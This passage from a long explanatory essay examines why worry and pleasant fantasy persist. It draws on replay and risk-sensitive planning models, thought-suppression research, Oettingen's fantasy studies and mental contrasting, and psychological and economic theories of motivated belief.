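Worry can also push beliefs toward unwelcome conclusions. After an evening of searching for ways the child could have been harmed, the parent has many reasons for fear and few for confidence, just as the widget designer had many reasons to expect success. Byrnes thinks some people find real flaws in their plans through anxious thinking, though he doesn't recommend it.

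### Does worrying pay?

Some psychologists think that worry persists because it brings a reward. Thomas Borkovec argued that most feared events never happen, so people learn to associate worrying with safety. Michelle Newman and Sandra Llera proposed a different reward in their contrast avoidance model, in which worriers dread a sudden drop in mood more than a steadily bad mood. Suppose the parent's mood is +3 when she is calm and would fall by 11, to −8, if the hospital rang. If she has already worried her mood down to −4, the same call lowers it by only 4, and if the child walks in instead, she feels a rush of relief.

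These two rewards differ in whether they suggest exploitation. If the parent really does mind the drop more than the long bad evening, her brain may be right about what worry will do for her rather than overrating it. Borkovec's reward, though, could rest on a mistake. Suppose the child comes home safely on 99 nights out of 100 whether or not anyone worries. The parent worries every night, so 99 of them end in relief, and her brain may give the worry some credit. To learn that worrying makes no difference, she would have to spend some nights not worrying, which she never does.

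Many people believe that dwelling on problems helps. *Multiple paths to rumination within a network analytical framework* gives the example of thinking that rumination about the past prevents future mistakes. It also cites a meta-analysis in which both such beliefs and the belief that rumination is harmful and uncontrollable predicted rumination and depression. We would expect people to believe in rumination's benefits if it is rewarded, and to call it uncontrollable if it captures their attention involuntarily, so the questionnaires support both explanations. Rumination may also cause these beliefs, since someone who ruminates a lot will probably form opinions about why.

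*Metacognitive therapy for depression* attributes the persistence of rumination more to the negative beliefs. If that is right, expected benefits can't fully explain why people keep ruminating.

### Worry as planning

Perhaps the parent imagines accidents because this helps her prevent them. A possible mechanism comes from research on animals. When a rat pauses or sleeps, cells in its hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, often fire in sequences that correspond to routes it has taken or could take. Neuroscientists call this replay. Mattar and Daw (2018) worked out which memory would be the most useful one to replay at any moment, and arrived at this rule:

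priority of a memory = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect on each visit to the remembered situation because the replay improved its choice there. Need is the number of future visits the animal expects to make, with later visits counting for less. In Mattar and Daw's simulated mazes, an agent that replayed memories in this order learned faster than one that replayed them at random.

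Suppose that remembering the night of the missed bus would lead the parent to ring her child's friend instead of waiting, which would make an evening like this one 6 points better. The memory's gain is then 6, and if her need for it is 5, its priority is 6 × 5 = 30. A memory of a motorway crash may be far more horrible, but if it wouldn't change what she does, its gain and priority are both zero.

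Under this rule, a memory's unpleasantness doesn't directly affect its priority, so thoughts of disaster can be frequent. But the rule also predicts that the parent will stop worrying once she has decided what to do, and won't start if she can do nothing. Real worry often contradicts both predictions. Mattar and Daw suggest that a fault in the process may underlie rumination. Their theory covers which memories are worth retrieving, but doesn't explain how a brain would find them.

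Chris Gagne and Peter Dayan explain more of the worry by adding a dislike of risk. They use a measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes up to some chosen share. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, write it as

CVaR_ζ(G) = E[G | G ≤ v_ζ(G)]

where G is the total reward, ζ is the chosen share, and v_ζ(G) is the value that marks off the worst ζ of outcomes. With ζ at 100% this is the ordinary average, and as ζ shrinks towards zero only the very worst outcome counts.

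Suppose there is a 1% chance that the child has had an accident, which would mean a loss of 1,000 points. Driving out to look loses 50 points in any case but would halve the harm from an accident. The average loss is 10 points for staying at home and 55 for driving, so a parent who judges by the average should stay. Another parent considers only the worst 5% of outcomes, and the accident makes up a fifth of those. Her average loss across them is 200 points for staying and 150 for driving, so she goes. Imagining the accident changes her decision and is worth 50 points by her own standard. Mattar and Daw's rule therefore gives that thought a high priority for her, but none for the first parent.

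A cautious planner can be far more frightened than the odds justify if she applies the same caution at every step. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that her child missed the last bus and, if so, a 1 in 20 chance of an accident on the walk home, which she counts as a loss of 1,000 points. The average loss is 2.5 points. If she averages over only the worst 5% of all outcomes, the loss is 50. If she considers only the worst 5% at each step, she assumes that the child missed the bus and then that the accident happened, so the loss is 1,000.

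*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) introduced these measures as a model of how people and animals plan. Mahajan and Seymour report that when Gagne and Dayan fitted the model to people's choices in a standard two-step decision task, many people proved highly risk-averse. *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (Gagne and Dayan, 2022) made the link to worry by combining CVaR with prioritised replay. The choices in the two-step task support the theory's account of caution, but they don't show that cautious people spend more of their spare time imagining disasters.

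Believing that one will be unable to cope could have a similar effect. Mahajan and Seymour describe a model by Zorowitz and colleagues in which a person values a future situation at (1 − β) times its best available result plus β times its worst. Suppose the damage would be 10 points if a parent acts later in the evening and 1,000 if she doesn't. If she trusts herself to act, her β is zero and she values the situation at −10, but with a β of 0.3 she values it at −307. Because this value carries back to earlier situations, she may start to feel afraid when the child is only putting on a coat.

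None of this explains why the parent goes over the same accident 20 times, but forgetting might. Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, start from the finding that people who did well in a planning task tended to replay the actions they had found to be worse, and then avoided them more. Antonov and colleagues show that such replay helps an agent that forgets, because its memory of why an option was bad fades and needs refreshing. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain simply discards what it dislikes. But as Sharp points out, the hippocampus can run through four actions in 150 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to notice, so the rules for replay may not apply to conscious worry.

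It is also unclear whether replay is planning. *The hippocampus as a generative model* cites one study in which animals replayed an aversive path before avoiding it, and another in which replay was unrelated to the animal's next choice. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* reproduces the existing findings with a model of memory alone, without assuming that replay improves behaviour. If that account is right, the parent might think of an accident because the dark street and the silent phone remind her of one, whether or not the thought is useful.

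### Why doesn't the planning stop?

Planning takes effort, so Sharp reasons that a brain should stop when a better plan is no longer worth the effort of finding it. He proposes that chronic worriers overvalue planning, give too little weight to the effort it takes, or set too high a standard for a good enough plan. A parent who can't rest until she has a plan she is 95% sure will get her child home safely may never find one. She may also imagine details of the evening that don't matter.

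*Anxiety involves altered planning* (2025) acknowledges that clinicians had suggested a link between anxiety and planning without showing how it works. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* cites studies that associate anxiety with a failure to stop planning about possible threats. In Sharp Lab's *worry as planning*, people learned which image would follow each image if they moved left or right. The lab concludes that people who worry plan about threats even when doing so only harms them, which would mean that usefulness alone can't explain their worry.

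Two recent theories explain why unwelcome thoughts persist without assuming that they bring any benefit. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) uses ACT-R, a computer model of the mind built from if–then rules. One such rule might be "if the child may be in danger, imagine how". Every danger a parent imagines meets the condition again, so the rule keeps firing until another rule interrupts it. The paper suggests that attention training helps people learn a rule that turns their attention elsewhere when a thought repeats. *Depression as inferential rigidity* describes rumination as reasoning from a fixed premise. Someone who is certain that "I am incompetent" is true will interpret each new event to fit that belief, so nothing that happens leads her to question it. Both proposals explain how a loop can continue, but neither has yet been shown to predict who will worry or for how long.

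### Trying not to think about it

The parent may be making things worse by trying to put the accident out of her mind. Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested this by asking people not to think of a white bear. Niczyporuk (2025), in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, describes the usual procedure. Two groups spend several minutes thinking and signal whenever the bear comes to mind. In the first period, only one group has to suppress the thought. In the second, both may think about anything. The group that suppressed the thought often reports it more than the other group in the second period, an effect known as rebound.

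Wegner explained the return of suppressed thoughts with two processes. One takes effort and searches for other things to think about. The other is effortless and monitors for the forbidden thought, which keeps that thought easy to recall. When the person gets tired or stops trying, only the monitoring continues. A parent trying not to think about an accident should therefore manage fairly well while she is rested, but the thought should return strongly later in the evening.

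The first half of this prediction has held up better than the second. People usually think of the bear less while suppressing the thought, unless they have another demanding task. Three meta-analyses found a small to medium rebound on average. But in one of them, 46% of the results were in the opposite direction, and the rebound was no longer statistically significant after a correction for bias towards small studies.

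A newer kind of experiment finds that suppression helps people forget. Participants learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some pairs while keeping the second out of mind. Later they remember those second words less well than words from pairs they hadn't seen again, even when paid for correct answers. Niczyporuk cites two meta-analyses that confirm a small to moderate effect in healthy people, though one of them found no significant effect in people with clinical or milder symptoms.

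Mamat and Anderson applied this method to people's own fears. Over three days, 61 people practised suppressing feared events and 59 practised suppressing neutral ones. In each of 36 trials per event, they saw a reminder for four seconds and tried to keep the event out of mind. Only one of the 120 participants remembered more details of the suppressed events afterwards than before. Six of the 61 who suppressed fears found them more vivid, but five reported the same increase for fears they hadn't practised on, so suppression probably didn't cause it.

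On a combined measure of mental health, the group that suppressed fears improved more than the other group, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). The most anxious people gained the most. After three months, people remembered the suppressed events as well as the unpractised ones, and the two groups no longer differed on the combined measure. The group that had suppressed fears was still less depressed than before training, while the other group showed no reliable change. The results are encouraging for suppression as a treatment, but the lasting benefit is uncertain. They count against the idea that suppression is the main reason bad thoughts return.

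### Which explanation fits?

The trial also bears a little on Byrnes's explanation. If anxiety merely replaces one dropped fear with another, suppressing some fears might have made the others more vivid, but on average it didn't. However, the participants were responding to brief reminders on a screen. Thoughts driven by strong anxiety, such as a parent's when a child is missing, might be much harder to suppress.

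A better test would expose people to a real but mild threat, such as a possible electric shock, and vary three things separately. If worry is planning, it should drop when people learn that they can't affect the shock. If it is involuntary attention, it should drop when they become physically calmer, even if the threat stays the same. If a reward sustains it, it should fade gradually as they learn that worrying brings no reward. All three explanations could be partly right. For example, the parent may start planning for good reasons and then be unable to stop.

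The simple claim that the brain discards unpleasant thoughts is false, but the planning and reward explanations could preserve the idea that valence selects thoughts. Each picture of an accident is horrible, but "working out where she is" may appeal to the parent. As with the horrible chore, this explains little unless someone can measure the appeal independently of whether the thought persists. Byrnes's own answer weakens the idea further by limiting valence to choosing among the thoughts that attention allows. It also needs some independent sign of when attention is involuntary.

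Worry could even be a case of exploitation, if the brain overrates the value of thinking for longer. At one in the morning, the parent has already rung everyone she can. Another hour of thought has perhaps a 1% chance of producing an idea worth 20 points, so it is worth 0.2 points, while the sleep she would lose is worth 5. If her brain has learned to put the chance at 50%, the hour seems to be worth 10 points, so she stays up and ends up worse off than if she had gone to bed. Sharp wants to measure such errors in real worriers, but the methods are still in development.

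## Does pleasant fantasy replace real effort?

If the brain keeps thoughts that appeal to it, pleasant daydreams are much easier to explain than worry. The harm they do is less clear. A graduate who needs a job can spend the evening writing applications or imagining her first day in a job she loves. Imagining the job is more fun but doesn't help her get it. If it also makes her less inclined to apply, her brain may be favoring the thought of success over the actions that would lead to it.

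The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen, who has studied this problem since the early 1990s, distinguishes expectations from fantasies. An expectation is a judgment of how likely something is, based largely on how a person has done before. A fantasy is a stream of thoughts and images about a future someone wants, and it can be pleasant or unpleasant however likely that future seems. A student who expects to fail an exam, for example, can still enjoy picturing the party after passing it. Wishful thinking distorts expectations, but a fantasy need not involve any belief about what will happen.

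### Dieters, job-seekers and patients

Oettingen and Wadden (1991), in *Expectation, Fantasy, and Weight Loss*, followed 25 women with obesity through a year of weekly treatment. At the start, each woman rated her chances of reaching her goal weight. She then read the openings of four stories, wrote down what she imagined happening next, and rated how positive and how negative the imagined events felt. In one story, she has finished the programme and is waiting for a friend she hasn't seen for a year.

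In Oettingen and Wadden's study, women with more positive fantasies lost less weight. The correlation was −0.34 after 17 weeks and −0.31 after a year, when only 20 women remained, so the evidence is weak. Fantasy seemed to matter only for the less optimistic women, who were still fairly hopeful. The average woman rated her chances at 6.2 out of 7, and a woman one standard deviation below average rated hers at about 5.5. Women with pleasant fantasies attended as many sessions as the others. Oettingen and Wadden suggest that fantasy affects impulsive eating more than considered decisions, and they call their findings exploratory.

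In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) tested the idea on four larger groups. They asked 83 male students in Munich how likely they were to find a suitable job, and how often they had positive and negative fantasies about starting work. Two years later, 40 of them reported their job offers and salaries. The second group, American students with a crush on someone, estimated their chances and completed eight romantic scenes. About five months later, they said whether a relationship had begun. Two days before a midterm exam, a third group imagined walking over to see their course grades, and the researchers recorded how their grades changed over the next six weeks. The last group, hip replacement patients, imagined their recovery the day before surgery, and physical therapists rated their progress two weeks after the operation.

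The table gives the main correlations. The adjusted figures compare people with similar expectations, or, in the expectation column, people with similar fantasies.

| Group | Outcome | Expectation (adjusted) | Fantasy (adjusted) | Fantasy (unadjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 job-seekers | Job offers | 0.41 | −0.39 | −0.26 |
| | Salary | 0.33 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| | Applications sent | −0.04 | −0.40 | −0.43 |
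| 77 students with a crush | Relationship | 0.55 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| 117 students on a course | Improvement in grade | 0.21 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| | Study effort | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 51 hip patients | Hip movement | 0.27 | −0.43 | −0.37 |
| | Walking on stairs | 0.37 | −0.36 | −0.23 |

In all four groups, confident people did better and people with more pleasant fantasies did worse, which is impressive given how different the groups are. The adjustment matters because confident people also tend to have more pleasant fantasies, so the advantage of confidence partly hides any harm from fantasy. But some of the effects are small. Before adjustment, fantasy accounts for about 1% of the variation in who started a relationship. The adjusted correlation between fantasy and grades, −0.16, is significant only on a one-sided test.

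The job-seekers sent eight applications on average. Going by the unadjusted correlation, a student whose fantasies were one standard deviation more positive than average sent about four fewer. If fantasy does harm by reducing effort, effort should account for the link between fantasy and results, but it clearly did so only in the exam study. None of the four studies replicated the earlier finding that fantasy harms only pessimists' results.

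The data give little support to the idea that these correlations arise because people with poor prospects console themselves with daydreams, since people with pleasant fantasies expected to do somewhat better than others. Among the hip patients, doctors' ratings of the joint before surgery were almost unrelated to fantasy (r = 0.04), and fantasy still predicted recovery after Oettingen and Mayer adjusted for those ratings, weight and sex. The consolation explanation is harder to rule out for the job-seekers, because dread of rejection may lead a student both to send few applications and to daydream to feel better. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) describe fantasies as arising from unmet needs, particularly when a person can't satisfy the need at the time.

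### What happens when people are told to fantasise

An experimenter can get around this problem by deciding who fantasises. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) reports four experiments. In the first, 164 female students spent three minutes imagining themselves in beautiful high-heeled shoes. For the next three minutes, half of them continued, and the rest questioned whether the shoes would really be so wonderful. The researchers measured systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure after each heartbeat, because it tends to rise when people prepare for effort. It fell by 1.7 mmHg in the students who kept fantasising and rose by 0.2 mmHg in those who questioned the fantasy. The difference is barely statistically significant and is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

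In the second experiment, 50 students imagined either winning a $200 essay prize or things going badly with it. Those who imagined winning then felt less excited, enthusiastic and active (2.2 against 2.8 on a five-point scale). However, the unpleasant images may have energised the other group, so the third experiment compared students who imagined an ideal week with students who imagined whatever came to mind about the week ahead. The positive group again felt less energetic (2.3 against 3.0). A week later, the 40 students who returned rated how well they had coped. The positive group gave lower ratings (5.7 against 6.6), and initial energy statistically accounted for the difference. The true size of this gap is uncertain, because the two averages are hard to reconcile with a standard deviation of about 1.3 on a scale that ends at 7.

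The fourth experiment is the most informative. Eighty students who had gone at least four hours without food or drink ate six dry, salty crackers. Half of them could then drink as much water as they liked, and the others stayed thirsty. Each student imagined either getting an A in an exam or drinking a big glass of iced water. Among those who had drunk, blood pressure fell by 7.1 mmHg after the exam fantasy and 1.6 after the water fantasy. Among the thirsty students, it fell by 4.5 after the water fantasy and did not change after the exam fantasy. So a fantasy's effect depended on what the person most needed, which general relaxation from imagining something nice can't easily explain.

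Kappes and Oettingen propose that people who picture a success partly experience it as achieved, so their bodies relax as they would after a real success, leaving less energy to pursue it. Oettingen and Mayer also suggest that ideal fantasies leave out the obstacles, so people don't prepare for them. The hip study fits the first explanation better. Two raters scored how perfect and effortless each patient's imagined recovery was, and their scores did not predict actual recovery once the researchers controlled for how good the fantasy felt. However, patients may not have written down everything they imagined.

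Other evidence fits less well with the first explanation, that imagining a reward partly satisfies the desire for it. In Walter Mischel's experiments on waiting, thinking about eating a marshmallow made children more likely to take one immediately than to hold out for two. If the explanation were right, waiting should have become easier. Oettingen and Reininger also say that fantasies don't satisfy people's needs. Perhaps imagining a reward makes people want it more when it is within reach, but relaxes them when it would take months of work. Oettingen and Mayer limit their claim to goals that are hard to reach, and Kappes and Oettingen cite work in which imagining an easy action, such as accepting a free trial of cable television, made people more likely to do it.

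A fall in blood pressure may also show only that the person is calm, which is often the purpose of a daydream, and not that they have given up. Kappes and Oettingen accept that positive fantasy is useful for relaxing, and that it may help someone concentrate when a need can't be met anyway. Only their third experiment followed people's lives afterwards, and it relied on a small number of students to report on their own week.

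### Does imagining success always hurt?

Oettingen co-wrote all three papers behind the main findings above, but some experiments by other researchers point the same way. In one that Kappes and Oettingen cite, people who pictured perfect dart throws scored lower than people who pictured missing and correcting their aim. In another, people who imagined failing at a word puzzle solved more of it than people who imagined succeeding, but the result reversed when the experimenters first asked participants how well they expected to do. The effect may therefore not be very robust in ordinary life, where people often think about their chances.

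Moreover, *Imagery Interventions in Health Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 26 studies, reports that interventions that ask people to imagine things have small positive effects on average. This may not contradict Oettingen, because it matters what people imagine. Picturing the tedious steps towards a good grade helped students more than picturing the moment of receiving it. *Changing eating behaviour vs. losing weight* (2012) describes a similar pattern among 126 women over six weeks of a weight-loss programme. Those who focused on what they ate did better, and those who focused on losing weight tended to do worse. However, the women chose their own focus, so those who were already struggling may have thought more about their weight.

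### Setting the wish beside the obstacle

In Oettingen's remedy, mental contrasting, the graduate imagines her first day in the job and then pictures whatever in her present life stands in the way, such as her habit of putting off applications because she fears rejection. If she thinks her chances are good, she treats the obstacle as something to deal with and commits herself more firmly. If she thinks they are poor, she should let the wish go and try something else. *Mental contrasting and goal commitment* describes experiments in which contrasting raised people's energy when they expected to succeed, and the extra energy accounted for their stronger commitment.

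Byrnes assumes that the values of a thought's parts add up, which may explain why this could work. If the job contributes +5 to a thought and writing applications contributes −3, the fantasy is worth +5 because it leaves out the applications. Once she includes them, the thought is worth only +2, but it is now a plan she can act on. This is an interpretation of the method, and no experiment has measured these values.

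Cross and Sheffield's *Mental contrasting for health behaviour change* (2019) combined studies totalling 1,528 people and found that mental contrasting improved health behaviour by 0.28 standard deviations after up to four weeks and by 0.38 after up to three months. Many researchers add an if–then plan, such as "if I catch myself putting it off, I will write one sentence". Wang, Wang and Gai's *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (2021) combined 24 trials of contrasting with these plans and found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations. Correcting for missing unfavourable studies lowered the estimate to 0.24, which would put the average person who used the method ahead of about 60% of those who did not.

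The true benefit may be smaller still, at least when people do the exercise alone. Every trial with an effect above 0.5 had 80 participants or fewer. The two largest trials, with 87% of all the participants, tested an eight-minute exercise for students on online courses and had effects of 0.09 and 0.06. Sessions with an experimenter had larger effects than written or online exercises (0.47 against 0.28, leaving out those two trials).

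These trials also can't show whether fantasy alone does harm. They compared the whole method with no treatment, or added it to other help that both groups received, so the gains could come from making a plan or from spending time thinking about a goal. But people who use mental contrasting still do slightly better than people who don't, even though it begins with a pleasant fantasy, so the next step seems to undo any harm the fantasy does.

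### When daydreaming takes over

Some people daydream for hours a day. In 2002 the psychologist Eli Somer introduced the term "maladaptive daydreaming" for fantasy so extensive that it replaces human contact or interferes with work or study. Researchers usually measure it with the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale, a 16-item questionnaire about things such as the urge to daydream, the distress it causes and the tasks it disrupts. The standard psychiatric manuals do not list maladaptive daydreaming as a disorder.

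There is no firm figure for how common maladaptive daydreaming is, because estimates depend on self-reports and on where researchers set the cut-off. Many studies have also recruited participants from online groups for people who already think they have the problem. It often accompanies depression, attention problems and obsessive symptoms, and it is hard to tell which came first.

These daydreamers know that their imagined worlds aren't real, yet many want to stop and find it difficult. Their brains may overestimate the value of another hour of fantasy. But if the daydreams reliably relieve a miserable day, the brain's prediction of relief could be accurate, while the harm to work and friendships builds up slowly.

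### Is this exploitation?

Ordinary daydreams plausibly meet the first two of the four conditions for exploitation, if Byrnes is right that a learned evaluator helps determine which thoughts continue. Whether they meet the third, that the evaluator scores the daydream too high, depends on what the evaluator is predicting.

If the brain's value predictor is estimating how pleasant the next few minutes of fantasy will be, it is probably accurate. People also don't seem to mistake fantasies for forecasts. A graduate, for example, can enjoy imagining a job she knows she is unlikely to get. In Oettingen's studies, expectations and fantasies correlated at between 0.21 and 0.45, so they shared at most about a fifth of their variation.

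She could still overrate the fantasy without believing it. Suppose an evening of daydreaming is worth 3 points of enjoyment. Writing applications would take 2 points of effort and give her a 10% chance of a job worth 100, so it is worth 8 overall. If her brain predicts both values correctly, she writes the applications. But if it adds even a tenth of the real job's value to the daydream, she predicts 13 points from daydreaming, chooses that instead, and ends up 5 points worse off. The fall in blood pressure after a fantasy about a pressing need may be a sign of this error, but it would also occur if the fantasy were simply soothing.

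A simpler explanation for a wasted evening is impatience. She may value the daydream correctly but give too little weight to the job because it is months away. Impatience would lead her to watch television just as readily.

The last condition is that daydreaming causes a real loss compared with daydreaming less or not at all. Sending four fewer applications over two years could easily matter to someone who would otherwise send eight, but the figure of four comes from a correlation in 40 men. The experiments, which can show cause and effect, found brief changes in energy and one difference in how people rated their week. The loss must also be larger than the pleasure of the daydream, which some economists count as a benefit in its own right. The loss stays small if imagined rewards soon lose their appeal, as the psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued.

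A better experiment would have some job-seekers fantasise about success and others about something equally pleasant but unrelated, then compare how many applications each group sent over the next month. If the first group sent fewer, impatience and relaxation could not explain the difference. The researchers would also need to ask what each person had expected from the daydream, since someone who wanted only a pleasant evening may have got what her brain predicted.

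## How do psychologists and economists explain beliefs shaped by desire?

People sometimes come to believe things because they want them to be true. Early social psychologists took this for granted, but in the 1970s critics argued that ordinary reasoning from past experience could produce the same beliefs. A student who blames a failed exam on bad luck may be protecting her pride. But if she has passed every earlier exam, bad luck is the likelier cause, and she may have simply inferred this from her record. Psychologists could explain the results of almost any experiment either way, and some concluded that experiments couldn't settle the matter.

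In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) suggested that the dispute had lasted partly because researchers had neglected to ask how a wish could change a conclusion. Most psychologists still start from her answer.

### Finding reasons for a wanted conclusion

Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, and uses the memories and rules of reasoning that seem most appropriate. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer and uses those that seem most likely to lead to it.

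A student who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers her successes more readily than her failures. She may also build a theory, perhaps that stubborn people like her tend to succeed. She then has a plausible case, and doesn't notice that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted the opposite conclusion. In Kunda's account, she is trying to be rational. She wants a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and if she can't construct one, she has to accept the unwelcome answer.

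Some experiments show this limit. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to think that introversion is desirable and others to think that extraversion is. Both introverts and extraverts shifted their self-descriptions towards the favoured trait, but the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did. In 1959, Festinger and Carlsmith got people to tell someone else that a boring task was very enjoyable. Afterwards they rated the task at only 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a typical starting opinion of −0.45.

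Limits like these suggest that people consult what they already know, though they don't show that the search is biased. The better evidence for that comes from memory itself. People who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall times when they had been introverted, and slower to recall times when they had been extraverted. (Hearing about successful introverts might also bring such memories to mind without any wish being involved.)

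Accuracy goals often help people reason better. People rely less on first impressions if they learn, before seeing the evidence, that they will have to justify their judgments to others. Learning this afterwards makes no difference, presumably because they have already taken the evidence in carelessly. Accuracy goals can't help people who don't know a better way to reason. In one experiment, accuracy goals made judgments worse because people who thought harder gave more weight to irrelevant details.

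A person can have both kinds of goal at once. Kunda describes a study in which people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more, as people who wanted to be accurate would, but they also liked the person more. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, also separate the two kinds of goal, but find it much less clear which wishes bias reasoning. A coffee drinker may dismiss a study of coffee's dangers because she enjoys coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of who she is. Some psychologists suspect that all motivated reasoning protects a person's self-image. But Hutmacher and colleagues also cite similar biases in simple reinforcement learning tasks that have nothing to do with the self. Nobody knows whether these biases share a mechanism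 with those that protect self-image. If they do, the brain's value learning would be an obvious candidate.

Kunda deliberately did not address how the brain represents a wish, and her theory doesn't explain why a wish should affect memory. Economists suggest that it does because some beliefs are worth having even when they are false.

### Beliefs that pay

In standard economics, information can't make a person worse off, because they can ignore it if it doesn't improve a decision. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, contrast this view with the economist Thomas Schelling's description of "the mind as a consuming organ". People enjoy some beliefs and suffer from others, so they may hold a belief partly because of how it feels.

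In 1982, George Akerlof and William Dickens built the first well-known economic model in which people choose their beliefs. Workers in the model see an industry's dangers accurately when they decide to enter it, and they know they will play those dangers down once they are in the job. They do so to feel less afraid, but as a result they may not buy safety equipment they need.

Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, developed a more general theory. It relies on anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress that people feel now because of what they expect later. Someone who expects to be rich next year is happier today, but she will also spend too much today. Brunnermeier and Parker don't let her enjoy the belief while saving as though it were false. The best beliefs are those that maximise her average well-being over her life:

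W = E[(1/T) × Σ Ê_t(U)]

U is the utility of everything she consumes over T periods. Ê_t is the average under her beliefs at time t, and E is the average under the true probabilities. Her beliefs affect W because they determine both how she feels while she waits and what she does.

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a hard-wired, subconscious process sets a person's beliefs, so she never decides to deceive herself. She then makes the best decisions she can, unaware that her beliefs are biased. Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people might start with a hopeful guess and check it more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences.

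Their theory can explain why someone who avoids most risks still buys lottery tickets. She can overestimate her chance of winning only if she has a ticket, so she buys one to enjoy imagining a win. The theory also allows people to be optimistic about different things, even if they start out identical. In one calculation, such people can bet on a stock that has a 75% chance of doing well. At the market price, 78% of them put the chance at 82% and buy the stock, while the other 22% put it at 38% and bet against it. Both groups overestimate the chance that their own bet will succeed.

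### A worked example

An invented example shows how such a balance works. A man is worried that his employer will close. The true chance is p, and he believes it is q. Dread costs him a·q, so it grows with the chance he has in mind. Mistaken plans cost him b(q − p)², so a small error does little harm and a large one does a lot. His total cost is

a·q + b(q − p)²

This is lowest where a + 2b(q − p) = 0, which gives

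q = p − a/(2b)

With p = 0.5, a = 0.2 and b = 1, the best belief is 0.40. An accurate belief of 0.50 would give him a total loss of 0.10, all from dread. At 0.40, his total loss is 0.09, with 0.08 from dread and 0.01 from error.

The formula shows why a little optimism is nearly always worthwhile in these models. Moving from 0.50 to 0.49 reduces dread by 0.002 and increases losses from mistakes by only 0.0001. Moving from 0.40 to 0.39 would reduce dread by the same amount but increase those losses by 0.0021, so he should stop at 0.40. Brunnermeier and Parker similarly say that a small bias brings a first-order gain and only a second-order loss.

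If the penalty for mistakes doubles, so that b = 2, the best belief rises to 0.45 and the bias halves. Models of this kind therefore predict that paying people for accuracy will make them less biased. But higher stakes may also increase dread. If a and b both double, the best belief stays at 0.40, so a test must raise the penalty for error without making the outcome more frightening. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, used a similar trade-off and found that larger bonuses helped only when extra effort could give people better information. This is closer to Kunda's view that wanting to be accurate does little for people who have no means of doing better.

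### Forgetting as a way to keep going

A false belief can be useful as well as comforting. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole give three reasons for wanting to think well of oneself: it feels good, it helps in impressing others, and it helps people persist with hard tasks. They focus on persistence because many people lack willpower when it is time to make an effort.

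Consider a student who will have to revise for an exam in June. Revising costs her c and passing is worth V. Her chance of passing if she revises is θ, and δ is the ordinary discount on later rewards. From January's point of view, revising is worthwhile if θ is above c/(δV). But when June comes, the effort is immediate and the reward isn't, so she multiplies the reward by a further number β, which is less than one, and revises only if

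θ > c/(βδV)

Suppose the effort of revising takes away 30 points, passing is worth 100, β is 0.6 and we ignore δ. In January she wants to revise in June if her chance of passing is above 30%, but in June she will do it only if her chance is above 50%. If a bad result in a January practice test means her chance is 40%, revising would still gain her 10 points on average, but she won't do it if she remembers the result in June. In January she would therefore prefer to forget the result by June.

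Here the earlier self influences the belief by managing what the later self will remember, in order to increase her welfare as judged in January. The risk is overconfidence. If the practice test had shown only a 10% chance of passing, forgetting it could lead her to spend 30 points of effort on an exam she will very likely fail.

Bénabou and Tirole also assume that people have some idea of how their memories work. In June the student remembers no bad result, but she knows that she tends to forget them. Suppose a good practice test indicates a 60% chance and a bad one 40%, and she forgets every bad result. If three in four tests go well, her estimate in June is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%, so she revises whatever her result in January. If only one in four goes well, her estimate is 45%. She then doesn't revise even after a good result, because she can't trust her memory of it, and she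 misses an average gain of 30 points. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that positive thinking can be self-defeating and that people may engage in it anyway.

Habits of self-deception are hard to break. Someone who knows that she forgets bad news doesn't rely much on her good memories, so forgetting a bit more is fairly safe. Denying bad news would be more dangerous for someone who is usually honest with herself, because she acts boldly on good news.

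The bias can also reverse. If the exam is pass or fail and a talented student could pass with little work, confidence will tempt her to coast, so she may do better to remember her past successes as luck.

Self-deception looks less useful as a source of comfort when people know they tend to forget bad news. In the example where three tests in four go well, an honest student's estimate is 60% after good news and 40% after bad news, so it averages 55%. The forgetful student's estimate also averages 55%. If comfort is proportional to the estimate, forgetting gives her no more comfort overall, because self-doubt after good news offsets the comfort she gains after bad news. Bénabou and Tirole point out in their 2016 paper that self-deception then has only drawbacks. Brunnermeier and Parker avoid this result because the people in their model never suspect that they are deceiving themselves.

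Memory does seem to be as selective as such models require. The 2016 paper describes an experiment in which people answered four questions from an intelligence test, and two months later saw those questions again with two new ones and all the answers. The experimenters paid them for recalling correctly how they had done. People were six times as likely to remember getting right a question they had got wrong as to make the opposite mistake. For the new questions, 56% remembered answering correctly and 9% remembered answering incorrectly. Some of this may be ordinary hindsight, since an answer often looks obvious once someone has read it.

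### Errors that nobody wanted

In all these models, a false belief benefits the person who holds it, but in other theories, desire produces the error without any such benefit.

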